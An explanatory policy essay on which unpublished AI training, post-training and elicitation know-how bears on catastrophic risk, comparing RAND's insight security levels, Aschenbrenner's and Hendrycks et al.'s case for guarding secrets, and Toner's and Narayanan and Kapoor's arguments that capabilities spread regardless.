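# Algorithmic secrets and catastrophic risk: which AI know-how matters, and whether guarding it slows proliferation

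## What algorithmic secrets are and which of them bear on safety

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It may be a way to train a model with less computing power, a set of practice tasks that teaches a model to work alone for hours, or a style of prompting that gets better results from an existing model. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold many of these secrets and keep them mostly because competitors would like to have them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, raises a further concern that such secrets could let people train powerful models with fewer resources, or unlock abilities that no earlier model had.

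Some of those abilities, here called dangerous capabilities, could materially help someone cause mass harm. The usual examples are help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and autonomous AI research. Proliferation is the spread of these capabilities to more actors. If a secret would make a dangerous capability easier to acquire, keeping it might slow proliferation. People who have thought hard about this disagree on whether it would, and on what harm the secrecy would do. They also tend to argue about different things, because "algorithmic secrets" covers a great deal of know-how that has nothing to do with weapons.

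### How a model gets its abilities

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights or parameters. In pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the network and adjusts the weights until the network captures the patterns in the data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a method gets from a given amount of training compute.

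Post-training is everything a developer does to the model after the first large training run. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward. When a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, people don't have to grade the attempts. An RL recipe is the combination of tasks, reward checks, settings and infrastructure that makes RL work on a language model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone.

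A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. To act, it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop to work in. A coding agent, for example, is a model in a harness that lets it open files, run commands, read error messages and try again. The same model can perform far better with a good harness than with a poor one. Elicitation is the craft of getting a trained model to show its full capability, through prompting, tools, extra computation at run time or light fine-tuning.

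Capability can also spread without the secret behind it being revealed. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which transfers some of the capability without the weights or the training recipe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have made highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art system.

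### RAND's definition and its three categories

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a detailed report published in July 2026 by the American research organisation RAND, defines algorithmic insights as new methods and design know-how that make AI systems materially better, for example in efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. These insights can be published or unpublished, so an algorithmic secret is an algorithmic insight that its holder has kept back. The definition includes both the idea and its working implementation. It excludes model weights, raw datasets and computing power, as well as general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has packaged that knowledge into a proprietary implementation. For example, it includes a new method for cleaning training data but not the data itself.

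RAND sorts insights by the stage at which they apply. Training-time insights include network designs such as the transformer, on which most leading general-purpose models rest, and techniques for doing arithmetic at lower precision without spoiling the result. They also include scaling laws, which relate performance to compute, model size and data, and help developers plan how to spend a training budget. Post-training insights include methods for learning from human preferences and low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute because it learns a small correction to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Inference and deployment insights ("inference" means running a finished model) either make a model cheaper or faster to run, as quantisation does by storing the weights at lower precision, or improve its answers, as when a prompt tells the model to reason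 step by step.

The boundaries between these categories are loose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list scaffolding under inference in their main text and under post-training in their appendix, and distillation likewise moves between inference and training. This matters little for a security manual, but it means that the stage at which a technique applies is a poor guide to its danger. A technique that lowers electricity costs can be in the same category as one that lets a model solve problems it would otherwise fail.

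### What makes know-how hard to guard, and worth stealing

RAND's scheme describes an insight by six properties. Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily the insight gets out, while transferability and shelf life affect how much anyone would want it.

Size is how much information the insight contains. A prompt format fits into a sentence or two, while a bespoke training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for anyone to memorize. Access is who needs the insight for their job, and medium is where it is stored, such as source code, a design document, a slide deck or somebody's memory. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story published in the Indian Express in late 2026, shows how the medium can affect access. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company stored most of its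 code in a single repository, so anybody with access to the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. They added that it had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not hold the model weights.

Observability is how much an outsider can infer about a technique from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, but outsiders could easily spot the idea of a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, once one existed.

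An insight is transferable if it works across model families, hardware and tasks. Its shelf life is harder to define, because it could end either when a better technique makes the insight obsolete or when somebody else discovers it independently. Either event ends a company's commercial advantage, but an obsolete insight can still matter for safety. A superseded recipe may still be good enough to reach a dangerous capability, and if its successor is secret too, the old one remains worth protecting long after its owner has lost interest in it.

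Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between how valuable an algorithmic insight is and how much information it contains. Valuable insights can therefore lack the protection that model weights get from their large file size, which slows a thief down. The attention mechanism central to the transformer is conceptually compact, and participants in the group's expert workshop said that an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call.

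### Stolen weights and stolen know-how

A thief who takes a model's weights and has enough chips can run and fine-tune the model the same day, without doing any research. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that rival states could find stealing a finished American model far more appealing than building one, because frontier training runs cost nearly $1 billion and export controls restrict access to the necessary chips.

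Stolen know-how lets a thief train better models on their own hardware, in every later generation, but it doesn't include a model. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique used to teach language models to follow instructions in a way people found useful. Someone who stole it before publication would have had nothing to deploy, but could have improved every large language model they trained from then on.

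A training recipe is of little use without compute, data and engineers, and the engineers may be the scarcest of these. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of the people relevant to frontier AI development. Some know-how is also hard to transfer because it fits one firm's particular mix of models, hardware and agent software. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) raises this point when discussing why smaller developers might fail to catch up.

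The Chinese company DeepSeek is the standard example of clever methods making up for scarce chips, but it also shows the limits of that idea. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Someone with DeepSeek's methods and $5.6 million would still have had far fewer resources than the company did.

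Elicitation know-how is the main exception to this. Open-weight releases already supply the expensive part, the trained model, so a small team with a good fine-tuning method or harness can start at once. For this reason, RAND suggests that post-training and inference insights may deserve particular attention.

### Three types of recipient

Much depends on what the recipient of a secret already has, so it helps to distinguish three types of recipient. An individual or small group can rent a few chips and run and fine-tune open-weight models, but not much more. A mid-sized company has the engineers and money for serious post-training on another organization's base model or a modest training run of its own. A state-backed laboratory can pay for training at or near frontier scale, though it may not be able to get the chips. Compute-poor actors are those that cannot pay for a frontier-scale run.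 They include individuals, small groups, most mid-sized companies, and states without money or chips.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their ability to steal, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state operation with $1 billion. The classes don't measure whether attackers can use what they steal. A criminal gang might break into a laboratory and take a training recipe but lack the hardware to run it, while a mid-sized company might get the same recipe by hiring the engineer who wrote it.

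### A test for safety relevance

RAND sets out five grades of protection for insights, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately leave developers to decide which insights deserve them. Trade-secret law does not settle that choice either. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the American legal test: the information must not be generally known, it must have economic value to its holder because it is not publicly known, and the holder must take reasonable precautions to keep it secret. Harm is not part of the test, so a method for placing shoe advertisements can pass, while a prompt that gets expert help with a pathogen out of an open-weight model might fail because it has no economic value to anyone.

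A test for safety relevance needs different questions, and four of them do most of the work.

1. Does the item lower the resources needed for a dangerous capability? Resources here means money and compute, and also data, skill and time.
2. For which recipient does it do so?
3. Would others soon find it anyway?
4. Does it help defenders as much as attackers?

The first two belong together, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a dangerous capability costs C to reach, and a secret cuts that cost by a factor of k. The secret then brings the capability within reach of actors with budgets between C/k and C. If, to use invented figures, C is $200 million and k is 4, the cost falls to $50 million. A company with $80 million to spend can now reach the capability, but a group with $100,000 could not do so even if k were 100. A state-backed laboratory with $1 billion could already afford the capability,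 and it can use the secret to train a better model. As for real figures, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes differences of up to 61-fold in the compute needed for a given capability to know-how specific to one developer. The value of k also differs between actors. Scher cites work showing that the benefit of several of the most consequential innovations depends on the scale of the training run, so a saving measured at a giant laboratory may not carry over to a small one.

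The marginal risk of a disclosure is the harm it adds to what would have happened regardless, so it is lower if others would soon find the item anyway. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued innovations used in open frontier models and estimated the compute that went into developing each. According to Scher's summary, about half needed less than the equivalent of eight H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Many people have access to eight such chips, which suggests that many secrets could be rediscovered. But practitioners also report that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly, and finding out which ones work at scale takes far more hardware. The valuable secret may therefore be the list of things that did not work. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that such information seems to leak quickly,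 and that researchers have replicated breakthroughs from little information. Where this holds, others would soon find the item anyway.

The last question is about the offence-defence balance, or whether know-how helps attackers more than defenders. Skill at finding software flaws helps people patch them as well as exploit them. In one competition described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but the report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such help. Know-how aimed at one narrow domain can be easier to judge. RAND, for example, contrasts techniques that improve medical reasoning with techniques that lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction. Most training know-how improves capabilities across the board, so this question has the least satisfying answers.

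Five typical items fare roughly as follows. The entries are judgements about a typical case, and a particular item could easily come out differently.

| Item | Lowers the bar to a dangerous capability? | Main recipients | Would others soon find it? | Helps defenders as much? | Bears on safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-efficiency gain | Yes, along with the bar to everything else | Mid-sized companies, state-backed laboratories | Often, though gains that need testing at scale take longer | Roughly | Yes |
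| RL recipe for agents | Yes, where harm takes long autonomous work, as in cyberattack | Mid-sized companies and state-backed laboratories with a strong base model | Unclear; much of it is tasks and infrastructure | Depends on who has it first | Yes |
| Elicitation method | Yes, at very little cost | Anyone, including individuals with an open-weight model | Often, since trials are cheap | Partly; safety testers need it too | Yes |
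| Cheaper serving technique | Slightly; it cuts running costs | Anyone who already has a capable model | Probably | Yes | Usually not |
| Product-tuning trick | No | Competitors | Probably | Hardly applies | No |

The argument over guarding know-how is mainly about efficiency gains, RL recipes and elicitation methods. Efficiency gains let more organisations afford a dangerous model. RL recipes affect whether a model can complete a long task, and so whether it can carry out a cyberattack rather than just advise on one. Of the three, only elicitation methods put much capability within reach of a single person. A cheaper way of serving a chatbot, or a trick that makes its tone more agreeable, has commercial value to a rival but wouldn't help someone trying to commit mass murder.

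Some know-how developed for commercial reasons also bears on safety. Quantisation came into use to save memory, but combined with low-rank adaptation it also lets people fine-tune large open-weight models on much smaller machines. Serving costs matter when a model's performance depends on how long it runs. If an agent needs a thousand long attempts to break into a network, halving the cost of an attempt halves the cost of the break-in, so the serving technique has the same effect as an elicitation method. Product tuning can matter too, since a technique that keeps a coding assistant on plan through a six-hour session would work equally well for an intruder's agent. A company that decides what to protect by which product team owns it will misclassify some of its most sensitive know-how.

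## The case for guarding know-how to slow proliferation

The case for guarding know-how is that it gains time by slowing proliferation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. The strongest form of the case has four premises.

1. Know-how multiplies compute. A developer with better methods can get a more capable model from the same chips, or the same model from fewer.
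2. The leading developers hold know-how that others lack and would not soon find for themselves.
3. Developers can defend this know-how at a bearable cost.
4. The time gained reduces catastrophic risk.

The case for guarding know-how holds only if all four conditions are met. Guarding a method that multiplies compute by 100 gives little protection if rivals rediscover it within a month. Even a two-year lead does little for safety if the leader spends it building something more dangerous.

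### How much compute a secret is worth

The first premise has the most evidence behind it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. By that estimate, better methods alone made each unit of compute nearly three times as productive every year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a slightly higher figure in 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. He said in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the cost of producing a given level of intelligence was falling roughly fourfold a year.

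Aschenbrenner assumed a similar trend of about 3.2-fold a year, or half an order of magnitude. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", his word for the tools and extra training that let a model use abilities it already has. He concluded that if American developers kept their secrets, their advantage over Chinese developers could easily be worth a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He roughly guessed that American export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' compute costs about threefold, so on his figures a year of leaked methods would cancel out the effect of the controls.

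At 3.2-fold a year, gains from better methods reach a factor of 10 in two years and 100 in four. Even a 10x gap would require Chinese developers to miss two years of American progress and make none of their own. Unhobbling would shorten that period, and Chinese research would lengthen it. The 10x to 100x range looks like an estimate of what near-perfect secrecy could achieve against a rival that depends heavily on leaks.

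Aschenbrenner also thought some secrets would matter in a way that can't be expressed as a multiplier. In 2024 he expected developers to run short of training text, after which a bigger cluster would no longer produce a better model. He expected new methods, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training material that models generate), to get developers past this "data wall". A rival without those methods would be unable to get past it, however many chips it bought.

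Aschenbrenner correctly forecast how important the breakthrough would be, but it did not stay with one company for long. In 2025 Amodei told his CFR audience that reasoning models, which train partly on their own chains of thought, had reduced the need for data. He said that OpenAI had done this first and that other developers, including his own company, had since made such innovations too.

### Why secrets would need protection before weights

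Aschenbrenner argues that developers must protect their most important methods years before they need to protect weights equally well. Stealing the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have helped China little without the methods used to produce them. Stolen weights become a grave problem once the model is itself dangerous, and his worst case is the theft of a model that can automate AI research. But researchers invent the methods for building such a model well before anyone trains it. A leak in 2024 could have given a rival some of the methods for a model due in 2027, and the company could not have undone the leak.

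He supports the second premise mostly with the history of AI publishing. Until a couple of years before he wrote, AI researchers had published almost everything, including the transformer and the main scaling laws, and he thought this was why so many companies had fairly good models. Then the leading laboratories stopped publishing, and academic research contributed surprisingly little at the frontier. He expected the gap between the leaders and everyone else to widen considerably unless the secrets leaked.

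He was also sure the secrets were leaking. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important ones, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and he predicted that key breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months. He cited as evidence of theft a US indictment accusing a Google employee of taking AI code to benefit ventures in China. The Reuters account of OpenAI's shared code repository, published two years later, suggests that access inside at least one leading company remained broad. Neither source shows how much a rival gained.

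Amodei made the same complaint more briefly at CFR, where he said that many algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them, thought they might be succeeding, and asked the US government to help defend companies. He described no particular theft, and he has an obvious interest in the help because his company owns such secrets. Still, he listed espionage third among his security proposals, after export controls and government testing of models. He also called DeepSeek the first Chinese company able to make the same kind of engineering innovations as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. This worried him, but it also counts against the second premise, since a company that can make such innovations itself has less need to steal them.

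The best historical example in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* comes from the race for the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him to keep the result secret, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe made the same measurement in Heidelberg, got it wrong and concluded that graphite would not work. The Germans had no published figure to check against, so they turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner considers this the mistake that doomed their programme.

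Secrecy helped there because the rival made an error and lacked the information to correct it. The closest AI equivalent would be a laboratory that tries a training method at small scale, sees it fail and drops it, unaware that a competitor got it to work on a larger cluster. This could well happen with methods that are expensive to test, but it is less likely with cheap ones.

### What the time is for

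Aschenbrenner contrasts a lead of one to two years with a lead of one to two months. With the longer lead, he argues, the United States could spend an extra six months on alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) just as AI begins to automate its own development. It could also use its systems to develop defences against newly invented weapons. With the shorter lead, he expects both sides to race and skip precautions. He assumes the leader would use a longer lead in these ways, which depends on incentives and politics as much as on security.

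Delay could help against terrorists in a simpler way, because it doesn't require anyone to be ahead in AI. Amodei gave CFR the example of a model that lets an unskilled person do biological weapons work that now requires something like a doctorate in virology. He estimated that without safeguards, such a model could raise the number of people able to do highly destructive things from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions. Governments could use each year before such a model becomes freely available to stockpile treatments or improve the screening of DNA orders.

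### A rival state and a terrorist group

Advocates of secrecy often conflate these two aims. Aschenbrenner is mainly concerned with China. He also mentions Iran, North Korea and terrorists, but nearly all his reasoning about algorithmic secrets is about a rival with large clusters of its own.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are concerned with terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that terrorists are less predictable and so harder to deter, which means the powers have to limit what terrorists can get, as they already do with fissile material. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would limit the spread of a technology if it favours attackers and could cause catastrophic harm,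 and would widely share technologies that favour defenders. They think the limits should apply to AI for biology and to AI for attacking critical infrastructure, where operators may leave software unpatched for years.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a nonproliferation plan with three parts. Governments would track AI chips and stop smuggling, developers would protect weights and research ideas, and safeguards on deployed models would stop users from getting help with weapons. The second part covers algorithmic secrets and is less ambitious than Aschenbrenner's programme. They want security good enough to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders, but consider security against a superpower implausible. They say that at most American AI companies, a double-digit percentage of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security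 clearance. They argue that removing these people would drive talent abroad, and that the remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated.

They add that the attempt would make sabotage more likely. The two works therefore disagree about policy as well as cost. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to secure a long lead, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think a bid for a decisive lead would provoke an attack. Anyone citing both in support of guarding secrets needs to say which policy they mean.

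When the concern is a rival state, the aim is to stay ahead in general, so almost any secret that improves frontier training is worth keeping, even if it has no specific connection to weapons. Such secrets include efficiency gains, RL recipes and records of what failed at scale. Elicitation methods matter less because a state laboratory has plenty of people who can work out their own.

The order of importance is reversed for a small group. Elicitation and cheap fine-tuning methods matter most, and recipes for frontier training hardly matter. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar assumption in arguing for chip controls. They cite a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its performance on standard tests, and infer that an actor without chips cannot make much progress. Few secrets are therefore worth guarding to slow proliferation to small groups.

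Leaked training secrets can still help small groups indirectly. Suppose an efficiency method leaks from one company to another, which uses it to train a stronger model and then publishes the weights. Anyone, including terrorists, can then run that model without stealing anything. This seems to be the best nonproliferation reason to guard training know-how. It depends heavily on the weights being published, because a recipient that keeps them secret does not pass the capability on. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement against releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. This would block the route for those models, regardless of where the know-how came from.

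Most of their other proposals also protect weights. For research ideas, they recommend general precautions, such as limiting each employee's access to what the job requires, allowing employers to run stricter background checks, and having governments share intelligence about threats. These precautions are sensible, but they don't specify which ideas would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

### Whether the secrets are defensible

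Aschenbrenner admits that protecting algorithmic secrets would be hard but thinks it is feasible. He estimates that only dozens of people at a given laboratory need the implementation details of any one breakthrough, even if many more know the basic idea. A company could vet and monitor a group of that size. He compares AI laboratories with quantitative trading firms, which make money from mathematical strategies. Several people told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets.

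Trading firms show that an organisation can keep valuable ideas secret even when they fit into a short conversation. But these firms mostly protect themselves from other firms, and Aschenbrenner claims only that their standard of security would help against ordinary economic espionage. He thinks AI companies would need the government's help against a determined Chinese effort. His figure of dozens may also be too low for some methods because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, using a technique often means sharing it with engineers and infrastructure staff well beyond the research team.

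Aschenbrenner considers security measures that slow research by 10%. A company that adopted them alone would fall behind its American competitors, so no company has much reason to go first. He argues that if they all adopted the measures, the United States would keep a lead that grows at 90% of the normal speed, whereas leaks would otherwise leave it with no lead.

The comparison of 90% with zero leaves out the progress a rival can make by itself. Let the leader's normal rate of progress be 1, let security slow it by a fraction s, and let the rival progress at a rate r without leaks. If leaks would otherwise keep the two level, as Aschenbrenner assumes, then under secrecy the gap grows at a rate of 1 − s − r. Guarding secrets produces a lead only if s is less than 1 − r. Suppose security slows the leader by 10%. If the rival makes no progress unaided, the gap grows at 90% of the leader's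 normal speed. If the rival manages half the leader's normal pace, the gap grows at 40%, and a tenfold lead would take five years to build on Aschenbrenner's trend. If the rival manages 90% of that pace, the gap does not grow. These values of r are invented, but they show that how much slowdown is acceptable depends on how good the rival's own researchers are.

### What protection would demand

RAND's five insight security levels (ISLs) are the most detailed public account of what guarding know-how would involve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues match each level to a class of adversary, and each level includes everything in the levels below it. The levels build on RAND's earlier measures for protecting model weights.

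| Level | Adversary it is meant to stop | Main additions | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs working for days with up to $1,000 | Ordinary cybersecurity, such as multifactor login and encryption | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts over several weeks, with up to $10,000 | Sharing by need to know, security training, exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
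| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders, with up to $1 million | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies, with about 100 people and up to $10 million | Separate encryption for each compartment, systems cut off from outside networks, shielded rooms, strict travel rules | Likely to change how the organisation works |
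| ISL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | Isolated facilities, government-style clearances, no remote work, possibly housing on site | Severe, with security taking priority over convenience and even over keeping systems running |

The two aims call for different security levels in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop terrorist organisations and hostile insiders, which is the purpose of ISL3. RAND thinks frontier companies could probably begin work on that level today, and notes that defence contractors already work under comparable restrictions. Aschenbrenner wants to stop a top-priority Chinese operation, which requires ISL5. Even at that level, RAND says only that a system could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations. A company might need government support to reach ISL4 or ISL5, and years to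 build the facilities and vet staff.

RAND also allows a company to set different security levels for different assets. In its example, a company protects its weights at the fourth level but its insights only at the second, because it considers the weights the likelier target. Aschenbrenner's priority for 2024 was the reverse, with insights ahead of weights.

The main principle at every level above the first is compartmentalization, which means dividing know-how into separate areas and giving people access only to those they need. A company can't keep methods on a few guarded servers as it can weights, so the practical aim is to limit how much one dishonest employee or compromised account can expose.

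RAND illustrates this with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who selects training data. Another team has a secret recipe that saves a great deal of compute, and she needs to know how its efficiency depends on the mix of data. At a company with no compartments, a colleague posts the whole recipe in a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2 she asks her manager, and the other team sends a summary that answers her question without revealing the recipe. At ISL3 the two teams work in compartments with code names, and a monitoring system logs when the summary is sent. At ISL4 two people must approve the request, and the summary carries a hidden mark that would identify her copy if it leaked. At ISL5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her question goes through an administrative office, and the answer comes back on a storage device while two people supervise.

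In each case Dr. Chen gets an answer to the question she asked. Research may lose more from the questions she never thinks to ask because she can't browse the other team's work and notice a flaw or a connection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, saying that it is especially hard to confine people to a single compartment in AI, where researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The same barriers could keep safety staff and outside overseers from seeing what they need.

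The levels are based on expert judgement. RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 participants, ten in person and ten who contributed separately. It also interviewed eight experts and surveyed the literature. Participants rated how feasible each kind of theft was and how well each set of defences would work, and the RAND team adjusted the levels where the two did not match. Nobody tested a company at ISL4 against a real intelligence service, so the levels are informed estimates of what would be enough.

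The mix of participants matters for the third premise. RAND lists four under security engineering, four under security leadership, three under human intelligence and three under hardware security, but only one under AI research and one under AI safety. The panel was therefore well qualified to judge how thieves operate, but poorly qualified to judge how much a given restriction would slow research. Participants largely agreed about the first two levels and the danger from insiders. They disagreed about measures that would hurt productivity and about expensive physical protection. Those with an intelligence background mostly considered such protection essential, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted it was worth the money. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be a heavy burden, but they disagreed about whether the secrets justified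 it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgement to developers. They say it is highly contested whether society gains or loses when methods that improve AI in general spread widely, and they do not estimate the harm that would follow if a particular secret got out.

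## The case that know-how spreads regardless

Most opponents of nonproliferation accept that AI could help people commit mass harm. They doubt that anyone can keep dangerous capabilities scarce for long, and they would rather make society more resilient. They usually have in mind limits on chips, model weights and open releases, and few write about algorithmic secrets in particular, so only some of their arguments apply to guarding know-how.

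### Toner's argument from falling costs

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she accepts the premises of the usual case for nonproliferation but not its conclusion. The argument starts from AI's growing skill at coding and scientific research, which at some point could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon. The argument also holds that there are enough terrorists in the world that somebody will try, that society can't reliably stop them at present, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions of people. The conclusion, which Toner thinks Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang state most clearly, is that the only remedy is to prevent widespread access to the models.

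Toner's objection rests on a distinction between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target applies to the best systems at any given time. Building them keeps getting more expensive, so few organisations can do it and governments can keep track of those organisations. A policy with a fixed-capability target tries to restrict one particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox in a garage. The first developer to reach that ability may spend a fortune, but the cost then falls quickly for everybody else. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

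*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the same trend. One estimate put the computing cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, at $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

Stopping terrorists means restricting a fixed capability, so the controls have to reach more people every year. In *Helen Toner*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Inspections would then become more invasive and less effective, until inspectors were visiting a farmhouse because the soil on its few acres contained enough uranium for a tiny bomb.

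Toner's argument is against trying to deny access indefinitely. It is much weaker against a restriction meant to last a year or two, and she doesn't claim otherwise. She also excludes frontier targets, and thinks export controls could realistically reduce the number of players able to build the largest clusters. Aschenbrenner's case for staying ahead of China is therefore mostly outside her argument.

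### Adaptation buffers

Toner instead proposes using what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

For cyberattacks, she suggests warning the operators of power grids and other infrastructure, helping them rework their security, and building defensive tools with the best models before attackers have anything similar. For biological attacks, her list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks. Many of these measures don't involve AI. She says she is an expert in neither field and offers them as a sketch.

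Toner wants the buffer to start earlier and end later. Better forecasting and testing would let governments begin preparing before the capability arrived. She thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help. Limited, targeted nonproliferation would delay the buffer's end. She values the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private, with openly available equivalents appearing months or years later.

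Guarding know-how could also delay the point at which small groups can afford a capability. Toner treats falling costs as given, but costs fall partly because methods improve, and companies can keep those improvements secret. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to reach and a group has $100,000. If the cost fell fourfold each year, as Amodei described, the group could afford it in about five years. If secrecy meant that the cost to outsiders only halved each year, the wait would be about ten years. The halving is an invented figure, and the extra five years would disappear if anyone published the weights of a model with the capability, because the group would then need only the hardware to run it.

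Toner admits that a buffer might be too short, for example if somebody develops techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Attackers could immediately apply such elicitation methods to weights they already had, so defenders would get hardly any warning. Someone who agrees with Toner therefore has a good reason to keep such a method secret, at least until defenders have had a chance to respond.

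She also worries that defenders are slow. She told The Cognitive Revolution that a disaffected teenager could use a new model long before thousands of infrastructure operators had worked through their old code. She expects a dangerous transition period even if AI eventually helps defenders more than attackers. She thinks society's chances are poor if several threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption or a loss of control over AI systems.

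### Why AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more opposed to nonproliferation than Toner is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI is similar enough to earlier general-purpose technologies for familiar kinds of policy to work. They define nonproliferation as any policy that seeks to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight releases.

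They think such policies would fail in practice. The technical knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, they say, and many organisations share their complete code, data and training methods. States and rich companies can easily afford a training run, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost for everyone else. Malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule. Governments could monitor the data centres where developers train models, but this becomes less practical as training needs less hardware.

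Narayanan and Kapoor also think that relying on nonproliferation would make society brittle. If the main defence is that few people have the technology, one leak can defeat it. They add that if the market were concentrated on a few models, one flaw could endanger every product built on them.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that even nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. They see no equivalent in AI, because the core techniques are well known, states can match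 frontier capabilities within months, and open-weight models and paid online access put the public at most a few months behind.

AI does have a scarce physical input, advanced chips. Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as a modest and defensible way to keep a national lead, but a poor way to stop dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available. Unlike uranium, model weights can be downloaded, so a group can get the benefit of a training run without owning the chips used for it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The phrase "no physical bottleneck" is therefore too strong for building frontier models, but fairly accurate for using published ones.

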